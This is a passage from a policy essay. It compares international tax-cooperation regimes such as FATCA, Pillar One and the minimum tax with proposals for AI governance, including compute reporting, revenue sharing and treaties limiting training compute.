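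The largest gap is the United States, which never joined. It has exchanged data under FATCA since 2015, and in many of its agreements it acknowledges that it should send its partners as much data as it receives. Hakelberg writes that the Obama and Trump administrations both refused to do this. Forcing American banks to report on foreign customers would have turned the financial industry against FATCA and put the law at risk. Some tax evaders responded by moving their wealth from Switzerland into trusts in Nevada or South Dakota.

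*Redistributive hypocrisy* summarises a study by Hakelberg and Max Schaub that compared foreign investors' holdings in tax havens and other countries before and after FATCA. On average, havens lost more of this money when automatic exchange arrived than in the 2008 financial crisis. Holdings elsewhere grew rapidly from 2010 to 2014, and the gap between the two groups was larger when the comparison included the United States. The United States therefore seems to have gained business by not following the rules it imposed on everyone else.

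### Reports from multinationals

In 2015, governments agreed on country-by-country reports, which list a multinational group's revenue, profit, tax, employees and assets in every country where it operates. The United States takes part in exchanging these reports. If it had not, other governments could have demanded the report from an American group's local subsidiaries, so American companies were better off filing at home.

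The minimum tax's own information return requires much more, because authorities must check a tax calculation, not just look for signs of profit shifting. The table shows how long each system took to reach its first exchange.

| System | Agreed or enacted | First exchange | Time taken | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATCA | March 2010 | 2015 | About 5 years | Foreign banks |
| Common Reporting Standard | February 2014 | 2017 | 3 to 4 years | Banks |
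| Country-by-country reports | October 2015 | 2018 | Less than 3 years | Multinationals |
| Minimum tax information return | October 2021 (agreement on the tax) | Planned for December 2026 | Just over 5 years | Multinationals |

None of this is fast by the standards of the AI industry. The first minimum tax laws also took effect sooner, 27 months after the political agreement, but reporting spread more widely. Close to 100 jurisdictions were exchanging account data five years after the G20 endorsed the standard, while the OECD recognised only 50 domestic top-up taxes four and a half years after the minimum tax agreement.

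### What made tax reporting spread

A fixed template saved a great deal of negotiation. The OECD's *Standard for Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information* (2014) contains the reporting rules, a model agreement between tax authorities and detailed commentaries on both. A government could adopt all of it without bargaining over the terms with each partner. But a template is slow to change. Governments revised the standard in 2023, mainly to cover digital money and improve the data, and expect the first exchanges under the new version in 2027. Of 124 jurisdictions, 40 plan to take up to three years longer.

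The companies that report also had most of the information already. A bank knows its customers' balances, and a multinational knows its revenue in each country, though some companies had to build new systems to put the figures into the required form. A bank also reports on its customers rather than itself, so it has little reason to hide a customer's money once doing so costs more than it earns from that customer.

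Governments also had to trust one another with the data. Reviewers check each country's confidentiality safeguards before it receives information and again afterwards, and a country with serious problems must fix them to receive data. Curaçao suspended its exchanges in 2025 while it reviewed its own safeguards. The OECD's records contain no data for Russia's exchanges from 2022, the year it invaded Ukraine, which suggests that even routine tax exchanges can depend on wider relations between states.

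The United States, a single large market, backed FATCA with a 30 percent withholding penalty. The Common Reporting Standard has no comparable penalty, but FATCA had already forced countries to remove the secrecy laws that would have obstructed the standard.

### The rules for AI developers in late 2026

The nearest thing to an international system for AI is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023. The OECD has run the framework since February 2025. Developers can choose to answer a common questionnaire about how they manage the risks of their models, and the OECD publishes the answers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that an update to the framework came out in May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. The texts that G7 leaders adopted in June did not mention the process.

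Published answers need no confidentiality agreement, but a company will leave out anything it wants to keep from competitors. Outsiders also struggle to check what it does publish. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims in public documents from 12 AI developers and found that only 21 percent were directly verifiable from the information released with them. Ambiguous wording was one of the main problems.

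The European Union has stronger rules. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks) to keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission on request. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks if a model passes 10²⁵ operations in training, a tenth of California's threshold. It must then assess the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI by 16 months, according to Tanner and colleagues, but those rules are separate from the duties of model developers.

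California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is 1 million dollars per violation. For a company with 50 billion dollars in annual revenue, that is 0.002 percent of revenue, while the maximum EU fine would be 1.5 billion dollars, or 3 percent. New York has a similar law. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that California's legislature has also passed SB 813, which would have the state certify independent verifiers by 2028.

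Stan also shows why the independence of these verifiers matters. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The investigation used $400,000 worth of AI, and OpenAI paid for it. Companies usually pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors work under professional rules that AI verifiers mostly lack.

The American federal government relies on voluntary access. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a classified process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval. Tanner and colleagues point out that it does not mention testing, and that it gives the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal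 cybersecurity agency. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has its own testing agreements with five leading developers. It is unclear how its work will fit with the order.

A developer could therefore answer the OECD's questionnaire, send documents to the EU, report an incident in California and show its model to the National Security Agency, each in a different form. None of these arrangements routinely passes the information to another country. The AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with a foreign regulator if an agreement between the two sides guarantees adequate confidentiality. The EU therefore has a legal basis for an exchange, but would still need partners.

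### A proposal to report how companies use compute

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed a report much closer in form to a tax return. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that AI companies should regularly disclose how they divide their compute among uses, and that outside auditors should verify the figures. The group wants developers to slow down, and it expects that nobody would believe a promise to slow down without verified disclosures. But companies could make the disclosures without accepting any limit.

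*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how this would work. A company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, when it ran and on what type of chip. For research, the log would also point to the code and data. For inference (running a trained model to answer requests), it would identify the model and count the text processed. The company would then convert all its chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, and sort the jobs into categories.

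In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for research that makes its models more capable and 19 percent to serve customers. Another 2 percent serves customers and also produces data for training. Filters against misuse take 4 percent, other research takes 4 percent, and the remaining 7 percent is idle. The company might publish such figures every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve.

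Auditors would have to check whether a company used the compute they can see as it claims, and whether it has compute they can't see. Suppose a company reports a million chips. It might label a research project as customer service, which an auditor could discover from the logs. Or it might run the project on 50,000 rented chips that don't appear in any log. The auditor would then need purchase records, rental contracts or some check on the hardware itself.

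Dean and Larsen also suggest publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company says do not improve its models' capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If 10 percent of the compute in that category were mislabelled, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If 2 percent were mislabelled, the chance would be only 45 percent. Even then, readers would notice the project only if its description looked suspicious, and the company writes the descriptions. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

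They recommend starting with the framework that SB 53 already requires, then moving to reports where false statements carry real liability, such as financial disclosures. Securities law would increase the penalties for lying, but it does not guarantee full disclosure. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain that the company had not yet included its contracts to buy computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which they believe the rules require. An auditor looking for hidden chips would want to see those contracts.

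In a post of the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) add that regulators could write rules faster if companies had already built and tested the process. The minimum tax supports this argument because governments built parts of it on the country-by-country reports that multinationals were already filing.

### How close AI reporting comes to the tax model

Of the conditions, AI developers best meet the one on existing data. They already keep records of training runs, and cloud companies need usage records to bill their customers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies act as intermediaries for AI regulation, much as banks do for rules against money laundering. They concluded that cloud companies could probably tell from data they already hold whether a job was training or inference and how much compute it used. Without access to a customer's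 code and data, a cloud company could not see what data the customer trained on or whether the customer had run a particular safety test.

This would give governments a report from someone other than the developer, which is what made bank reporting effective. But some leading developers run their own data centres, and others have close ties to their cloud provider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, all sell Anthropic's models as well as computing power. A bank rarely depends so much on one customer. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had begun to create reporting duties for cloud companies, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

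Only part of a common template exists. The Hiroshima questionnaire is the same for everyone, but it asks for descriptions, which are harder to compare than bank balances. Even figures need agreed definitions. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguities in how developers count compute create loopholes in laws based on thresholds. For example, a company could leave out the compute it used to generate training data. As Dean and Larsen admit, the categories in the compute disclosures are also uncertain, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. If governments took four to seven years to start using a revised template, as they do for bank account reporting, an AI template could be out of date before it applied.

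Of the large markets, the EU comes closest to being able to penalize developers that don't report. It can require reports from any developer that wants European customers, and its fines are large enough to matter. But FATCA worked for the United States, which was demanding data from foreign companies and could retaliate if their governments objected. The EU would mostly be demanding data from American companies, and the American government has already shown over the minimum tax how it can respond. The United States has the market power to impose AI reporting on others, but it has made reporting to itself voluntary. If it did demand reports from foreign developers, its record on bank data suggests that it might not share much in return.

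The absence of the United States would also do more damage to an exchange of AI reports than it did to the Common Reporting Standard. France can tax its residents' accounts in Singapore without knowing about their accounts in South Dakota. But AI reports that excluded the United States would miss most of the leading models, unless developers gave the same information to European regulators.

Confidentiality is the condition AI reporting is furthest from meeting. A tax authority can use a foreign company's profit in Spain to check a tax bill, but it can't easily use that figure to build a competing company. A detailed report on how a developer trained its model could save a competitor months of work. Many governments now want AI companies of their own, so a developer might reasonably doubt that its secrets would stay with the regulator. Reviewers could inspect a government's data security,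 as they do for tax, but they would find it much harder to check whether officials had passed a useful idea to a domestic company.

National security makes the problem worse. If a model can find unknown weaknesses in software, other governments could learn from a full report what it can attack, and the government that receives the report first may prefer to keep that knowledge to itself. The American process for covered models is classified from the start. Under FATCA, banks' reports broke domestic privacy laws until governments signed agreements and changed those laws. Governments were willing to loosen privacy protections for bank customers suspected of evading tax, but they will be much less willing to loosen secrecy that protects their own intelligence agencies.

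The United States and China, which have the most compute, are also building separate institutions. The United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent, according to a United Nations panel that Tanner and colleagues cite. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, while the United States has gathered 24 signatories for Pax Silica, its initiative on technology supply chains. The members of each group could exchange reports with one another, but they would not learn what they most want to know about the other group.

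An exchange may be more realistic if it covers less. Tax authorities receive the balance of a foreign account and the income from it, not a list of every payment. AI regulators could similarly begin by sharing reports of serious incidents and total compute use, and leave out training methods and detailed test results. G7 leaders discussed incident sharing at their June 2026 summit. A report that a model broke into a company's network, for example, would warn other governments without revealing how the developer built the model. Sharing such reports would also give regulators practice in handling one another's information before they asked for anything more sensitive.

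## Agreements to share revenue

Sharing revenue is harder than sharing reports because much of the revenue one country gains comes from another. Officials finished almost all of the text of Pillar One, the closest precedent for sharing AI profits, but no country has collected any revenue under it.

### How Pillar One would have divided profits

Pillar One would have let countries tax part of the profit of large companies with customers there. In exchange, those countries would have dropped their digital services taxes. *The Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One*, the OECD's treaty text, gives the formula for the reallocated profit, which officials call Amount A.

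In the earlier example of a company with 100 billion euros of revenue and 30 billion of profit, countries share the right to tax 5 billion, which is a quarter of the profit above a 10 percent margin. A country with 4 percent of the sales may tax 200 million of that profit. At a tax rate of 25 percent, it would collect 50 million.

Many countries would have received less, because of a deduction for profit they could already tax. If the company had a subsidiary in that country earning 500 million euros above a normal return, the country would usually have to subtract 35 percent of that, or 175 million, leaving it with a new right to tax 25 million instead of 200 million. A poorer country would subtract 25 percent and keep 75 million. But where the company had few staff and little equipment relative to its sales, the deduction would rise to 90 percent, leaving the country with no new right to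 tax. Brazil, Colombia and India objected to parts of this calculation in footnotes to the text.

A country qualified for a share of a company's profit once the company's sales there reached 1 million euros, or 250,000 euros if the country's economy was smaller than 40 billion euros. The OECD expected countries to reallocate about 200 billion dollars of profit a year and to gain 17 to 32 billion dollars in tax, according to KPMG (2023). That gain was modest compared with the 155 to 192 billion dollars the OECD estimated for the minimum tax.

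The net gain would have come from moving much of the profit from low-tax countries to higher-tax ones. To prevent double taxation, another country would have had to give up its tax on the same profit. The first to do so would have been the places where a company earned the most relative to its payroll and equipment, typically those where it keeps its patents and software.

### Why Pillar One needed a treaty

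Under the minimum tax, each government charges companies on its own territory, so national laws are enough. Pillar One would have let France tax an American company that had no office in France. Bilateral tax treaties generally forbid this, and a French law could not change France's treaty with the United States. The convention would have overridden all the conflicting treaties between its members at once.

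National laws could not have solved double taxation either. France can pass a law to tax 200 million euros of an American company's profit, but it can't make another country stop taxing the same 200 million. The minimum tax avoids this problem because it mostly collects tax that no other government has collected.

The same distinction probably applies to AI. Each government could adopt a common minimum tax on AI companies without asking permission, but a country that wanted a share of profits already taxed in the United States would need American consent.

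### How the United States obtained a veto

The treaty could take effect only after at least 30 states, together holding at least 600 of 999 points, had ratified it. Negotiators assigned the points roughly according to where the affected companies have their headquarters. The United States has 486, China 94, Hong Kong 88 and France 56. Only the United States could block the treaty alone, because all the other countries together hold 513 points, 87 short of the threshold.

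The United States would also have kept its veto after the treaty took effect. Members could withdraw after five years, and the treaty would end if a withdrawal left the remaining members with fewer than 550 points, as an American withdrawal would have.

Negotiators had a sensible reason for this rule, since a treaty without the main headquarters countries would have covered few of the relevant companies and left many of the rest exposed to double taxation. But the rule gave the decision to the country whose companies would supply most of the reallocated profit.

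It also let a minority within that country block approval. Reuters' *OECD publishes treaty that would replace national digital taxes* (2023) noted when the text appeared that the US Constitution requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate to approve a treaty. That means 67 senators if all 100 vote. The Democrats had already failed to find 50 votes for their version of the minimum tax.

The estimated American loss of 1.4 billion dollars a year is well under 1 percent of federal corporate tax revenue. The voting rules therefore seem to explain the treaty's failure better than cost alone, since 34 senators could have blocked it for any reason. An AI treaty with similar rules would be at least as hard to adopt, because the leading AI developers are even more concentrated in the United States than large multinationals are.

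### From a finished text to new tariff threats

Officials published the treaty text on 11 October 2023, two years after the political agreement, with an explanatory statement of nearly 640 pages. In July 2023 members of the Inclusive Framework had promised not to impose new digital services taxes during 2024 if at least 30 jurisdictions, home to at least 60 percent of the affected groups, signed the treaty by the end of 2023, according to Deloitte (2023). Governments did not meet that condition, and they also missed the next deadline, in June 2024.

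Governments were very close to agreement by then. The OECD told G20 finance ministers that only one jurisdiction had objected to adopting the text that June. According to International Tax Review's *Amount B reservations holding up pillar one agreement, OECD reveals*, the objection concerned Amount B rather than the treaty. Amount B was a companion plan to simplify how companies calculate the taxable profit of their foreign marketing and distribution businesses. Because the members decide by consensus, one objection was enough to block adoption. Removing it would have allowed governments to start signing, but the treaty would still have needed the Senate's approval.

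In January 2025, President Trump rejected both pillars of the tax deal and renewed threats against digital services taxes. Bunn and Bray note that a truce between the United States and several countries with such taxes had already lapsed. Canada, which had stayed out of the truce, dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

Digital services taxes can raise more than Pillar One would have. France charges 3 percent of revenue. At that rate, a tax on all of the example company's 4 billion euros of local sales would raise 120 million, more than twice the 50 million available under Pillar One. Real digital taxes cover only some services, such as online advertising and marketplaces, so the difference is smaller for most companies. The treaty listed nine such taxes in eight countries for removal, including those of France, Italy, Spain and the United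 Kingdom. Some of these governments might have lost money by joining, and their main benefit would have been avoiding conflict with the United States.

### When an AI company makes no profit

Anthropic had revenue of 17 billion dollars and an operating loss of 567 million in the third quarter of 2026, Fortune reported that November in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Four such quarters would bring in 68 billion dollars, far above the treaty's revenue threshold. But the treaty shares only profit above a 10 percent margin, and Anthropic would have none, so a country would receive nothing regardless of its share of Anthropic's sales.

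Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was much larger, at 23.3 billion dollars, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes. The treaty excludes gains and losses from revaluing assets and debts, so much of that charge might not count. The operating loss alone produces the same result.

Profits might not change this quickly. If the treaty did not cover a company in the previous two years, it covers the company now only if its profit margin was above 10 percent in at least two of the previous four years and averages more than 10 percent over five years, including the current one. The treaty would therefore not cover an established AI company that moved from losses to high profits until its third profitable year. The company could then deduct past losses, some of them up to ten years old. Suppose it made a profit of 50 billion euros on revenue of 200 billion but still had 40 billion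 of unused losses. Only 10 billion of profit would count, which is less than 10 percent of revenue, so other countries would still get nothing.

The table compares what a country with 4 percent of sales and a 25 percent corporate tax rate could collect from two companies, in millions of euros. It leaves out the deduction for local subsidiaries.

| Rule | Revenue of 100 billion, profit of 30 billion | Revenue of 60 billion, no profit |
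|---|---|---|
| Pillar One, sharing a quarter of profit above the margin | 50 | 0 |
| Pillar One, sharing half of it | 100 | 0 |
| A 3 percent tax on local revenue | 120 | 72 |

Governments that want money from AI in the next few years therefore have a reason to tax revenue, the kind of tax that Pillar One was supposed to abolish. A profit-sharing agreement makes more sense as insurance against the possibility that a few AI companies become extremely profitable. It might also be easier to negotiate now, while nobody knows which countries those companies will be based in, though American negotiators can reasonably guess that the United States will be one of them.

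### A larger version of both pillars

The Windfall Trust, an organisation that works on distributing the gains from AI, has made the proposal closest to the tax deal. Its paper, *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, starts from the problem that governments rely heavily on taxing work. Across the OECD, income tax and social insurance contributions take an average of 34.9 percent of the cost of employing someone, while the average corporate tax rate is 20.2 percent and applies only to profit. If AI systems replaced many workers, governments could lose much of their revenue from taxing work and recover only some of it through corporate tax. The recovered revenue might also go to very few countries. Google, for example, pays more than 80 percent of its corporate tax in the United States, where it makes less than half its revenue.

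The Windfall Trust would gradually raise the share of profit that Pillar One reallocates from 25 percent to 30, 40 or even 50 percent. For the company in the first example, a 50 percent share would give countries 10 billion euros to divide instead of 5 billion. The Trust would also raise the minimum tax rate for the largest and most profitable companies, perhaps to 25 percent, and roughly estimates that this would bring in at least 400 billion dollars a year. National governments would still set the rates for smaller companies.

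Some objections also apply to ordinary corporate tax. Economists often prefer to tax people's income or spending, because corporate taxes can discourage investment. The Windfall Trust replies that very large AI profits would often exceed what a company needs to keep investing, so taxing them would do less harm. Companies might also split themselves into smaller units to stay below a threshold. The Pillar One treaty contained rules against this, but companies would have more reason to get around them if the penalty for being large were higher.

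The Windfall Trust expects tax experts to doubt the politics, and replies that its plan is long-term and that governments did things after the Second World War and during the pandemic that had seemed impossible a few years earlier. That is a fair answer to the charge that the plan is unrealistic today, but it doesn't address the design of the existing rules. American groups are now exempt from two of the three rules for collecting the minimum tax, so a higher rate would reach the largest American AI developers mainly through other countries' domestic top-up taxes. Doubling the share that Pillar One reallocates would double what the United States is asked to give up without weakening its veto. It would also do little for poor countries, which have few paying customers.

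### Promises, levies and public shares

Companies could commit to share their gains without waiting for governments to agree on a treaty. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits that amounted to a substantial share of the world's economic output. The promise costs little when a company makes it, because such profits are unlikely. World output is more than 100 trillion dollars a year, so even 1 percent of it would be over 1 trillion dollars, more than any company has ever made in annual profit.

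The weakness of such promises is that a company can revise them before they become expensive. In 2019 OpenAI capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares, of which the non-profit received about 26 percent. That stake may prove very valuable, but it is not what OpenAI promised. A contract that outsiders could enforce in court would be harder to escape, although someone would still have to decide who the outsiders were and how to spend the money.

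A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that developers use to measure and bill the use of their models, would raise money immediately. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that governments might take about 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model. Anthropic would have owed 510 million dollars on its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, when it was losing money. Customers would probably pay some of the tax through higher prices, and anyone running a freely downloadable model on their own computers could avoid it. A fixed charge per token would also become a larger share of the price as tokens got cheaper.

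A foreign government that imposed such a tax would also risk the same American response that France and Canada faced. The OECD's *The Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One* (2023), an overview published alongside the treaty text, gives three tests that together identify a banned digital tax: it depends on where the customers or users are, it applies only to foreign businesses, and it falls outside tax treaties. A token tax with a size threshold that only American companies exceeded could arguably meet all three. An ordinary sales tax on every AI subscription, foreign or domestic, would be safer. Many countries already charge value-added tax on digital subscriptions from abroad. This gives them some revenue from AI without any new agreement, though their own residents bear much of the cost.

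Taxing compute would be easier to administer in one respect, because officials can count chips more easily than they can trace profits. But the revenue would go to the countries that host data centres rather than those where the customers are. Developers could also put their next data centre somewhere without the tax, so governments would need a common minimum rate to prevent the kind of tax competition that led to Pillar Two. And a levy on chips would tax medical research and advertising alike unless governments exempted some uses, which would be difficult to define.

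The Windfall Trust also mentions public equity stakes in AI companies. These work better than a profit tax when a company is unprofitable, because shares can be valuable long before there are profits. There is a recent precedent in the American government's purchase of about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. But a government that owns shares in a developer has a financial reason to regulate it gently, and it can get cash only from dividends or by selling the shares. Stakes held by the United States would also benefit only Americans unless Congress chose to share the proceeds. An international fund could hold shares for many countries, but it would have to buy them at market prices or persuade the companies to donate them.

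The United States has already taken a direct share of revenue from AI chip sales. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, in exchange for export licences. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent.

These deals took months at most, because one government controlled the licences and could charge for them without anyone else's consent. Critics objected that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and that a government that profits from sales of sensitive technology has a reason to approve ones it would otherwise block. The deals are a precedent for how quickly a government can extract AI revenue, but hardly for sharing it, since other countries received nothing.

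### The OECD and the United Nations as rival venues

Governments are still pursuing Pillar One's original question. According to EY (2026), the OECD reported that members of the Inclusive Framework said in April 2025 that they were interested in resuming discussions on the digital economy. Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the G7 said it expected the members to reach a "shared understanding" of the problems by the end of the year. In October, seven years after approving a detailed programme for Pillar One, the members asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

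Many developing countries would prefer to negotiate at the United Nations, where they have more votes. The UN General Assembly voted by majority, against American opposition, to set up talks on a tax convention, and the United States walked out of them in February 2025. The talks are meant to produce a framework convention and two protocols, one of them on taxing cross-border services, including digital ones. Negotiators have three years and nine sessions to finish, according to *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026).

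The talks are on schedule so far. *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026), by Eurodad, a network of European campaign groups that supports the convention, reports that the leaders of the talks had published formal drafts of all three agreements by September 2026, about a year before the deadline. Negotiators still disagree on basic points in the drafts, which they took up at their sixth session, in Nairobi. On the fourth day, Zambia, speaking for the African countries, wanted to replace a duty to "explore" measures against harmful tax practices with a duty to "adopt" some, according to Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a page that the campaign group updates during the talks. Mexico, Switzerland, Belgium, Spain and Austria opposed the change.

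Rich countries also disagree with the draft's proposal to tax multinationals where they do business instead of where they report their profits. The Tax Justice Network supports this approach and publicised a study estimating that ending profit shifting would raise 394 billion dollars a year worldwide. It complains in *Biggest winners of UN move to make profit shifting obsolete oppose it* (2026) that the European Union and the United Kingdom would gain the most but oppose the text. They may doubt the estimate or prefer the OECD, where they have more influence. They also have more to fear from American retaliation than most UN members do.

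The UN can write a treaty without the United States, but a treaty the United States doesn't join can't override American tax treaties. France still couldn't tax the business profits of an American AI company with no presence in France. Some countries want the convention to oblige its members to renegotiate conflicting treaties, according to Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*. France could then ask for new terms, but the United States wouldn't have to accept them. If it refused, France could cancel its whole tax treaty with the United States, which also protects French companies in America, or keep taxing the revenue of American companies and risk the tariffs.

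## Agreements to limit or monitor compute

No government has yet promised another that it will limit its compute or open its data centres to foreign inspectors. Some have started talks or signed declarations about AI, and the United States has binding rules on who can buy advanced chips. But those rules serve its own policy, and it can change them whenever it likes.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

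The talks that matter most are between the United States and China. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The American text says "super intelligence" only because President Trump dislikes the name AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

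Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary who announced the American exemption from the minimum tax, also worked on this channel. In November he said the United States and China would share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports, however, that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

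Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, the main result on AI was an agreement that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve it (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That restricts how armies use AI, but not how much compute anyone has. They plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

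The United Nations has a wider forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 with all 193 member states, according to Tanner and colleagues. A second session will follow in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not authorised any after that. In consultations before the first session, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Most countries have little advanced compute, so they have more reason to seek it than to limit it.

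China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization appeals to the same wish. Premier Li Qiang suggested it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement a year later. That was quick, but Chinese officials present the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation, so joining probably required little of the signatories.

The rival American group, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, reports that critics find the group unfocused and its membership inconsistent, since it leaves out Canada and Mexico. *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the State Department prepared a letter telling 35 countries to choose between the American and Chinese coalitions.

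Ten countries then signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). They include Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates, and American officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign later, according to InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026). Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the signatories will set up five working groups on protecting sensitive technology but accepted no immediate trade restrictions.

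One small Pax Silica project could matter more for compute agreements than the declarations. In July the State Department offered grants for a system that records the origin of chips and minerals and speeds them through ports, beginning with a pilot in Panama. The system is meant to help trade, but a shared record of where chips go is also one of the first things a compute agreement would need.

### American chip export rules

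The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. Japan, the Netherlands and other allies in the supply chain later added their own controls. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese customers can buy with a licence. Bessent said in November that they had ordered few because China is trying to build its own chips.

Chinese companies could still rent better chips in data centres in other countries. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department moved to stop this. Its new restrictions extend to advanced chips in those data centres, AsiaOne reports.

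These rules limit only the compute of China and a few other countries. The United States could offer to relax them in exchange for Chinese limits. For now, Bessent describes the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is an argument against accepting any limit at home.

### Proposed limits and who would run them

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers fear that AI far more capable than humans would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would cover new models of a size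 that companies were already training in 2025.

A large data centre could break such a limit quickly. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. Running at full capacity, they would take a week to reach the monitoring threshold and about two years to reach the banned level.

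The plan would also prohibit some research, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that could later admit others. That structure would avoid the consensus rule that let Estonia hold up the American tax exemption, but most members would have no say over the rules. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist, that the United States would give up its lead, and that inspections could leak secrets.

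*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a "conditional" treaty that would allow large training runs unless auditors found a problem. A network of government AI safety institutes would audit developers above a compute threshold and could pause projects whose risks it judged unacceptable. That should be easier for governments to accept, since they would not have to agree in advance that large models are dangerous. But the treaty relies heavily on safety tests, and the UK's institute has said that such tests can't yet certify a system as safe.

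*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" that governments could use to stop training above a ceiling, such as 10²⁵ operations. Chips would have built-in limits, a registry would track them, and regulators would control their production and export. The paper compares its rules to a tax code, chip licences to income tax withheld from wages, and later inspections to tax audits. But this comparison is with how one government taxes its own residents, and it does not address a country that refuses to apply the code.

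Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that each country first regulate its own frontier developers. An International AI Agency would then set common standards and check that countries applied them. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to any country that failed the check. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs in a joint project. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely start without China, because of the general US-China rivalry, Chinese objections to the chip controls and American fears of espionage.

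The proposals disagree on where to set a threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists figures ranging from 10²¹ operations, in a treaty drafted by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵, from the campaign group PauseAI. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty sets it at 10²³, and Robert Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴. The table shows how long a thousand chips would take to reach each level, again at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Real training runs use chips less efficiently, so they take longer.

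| Threshold in operations | Who uses or proposes it | Time for 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | 17 minutes |
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues, for monitoring | 3 hours |
| 10²³ | Bilge | 28 hours |
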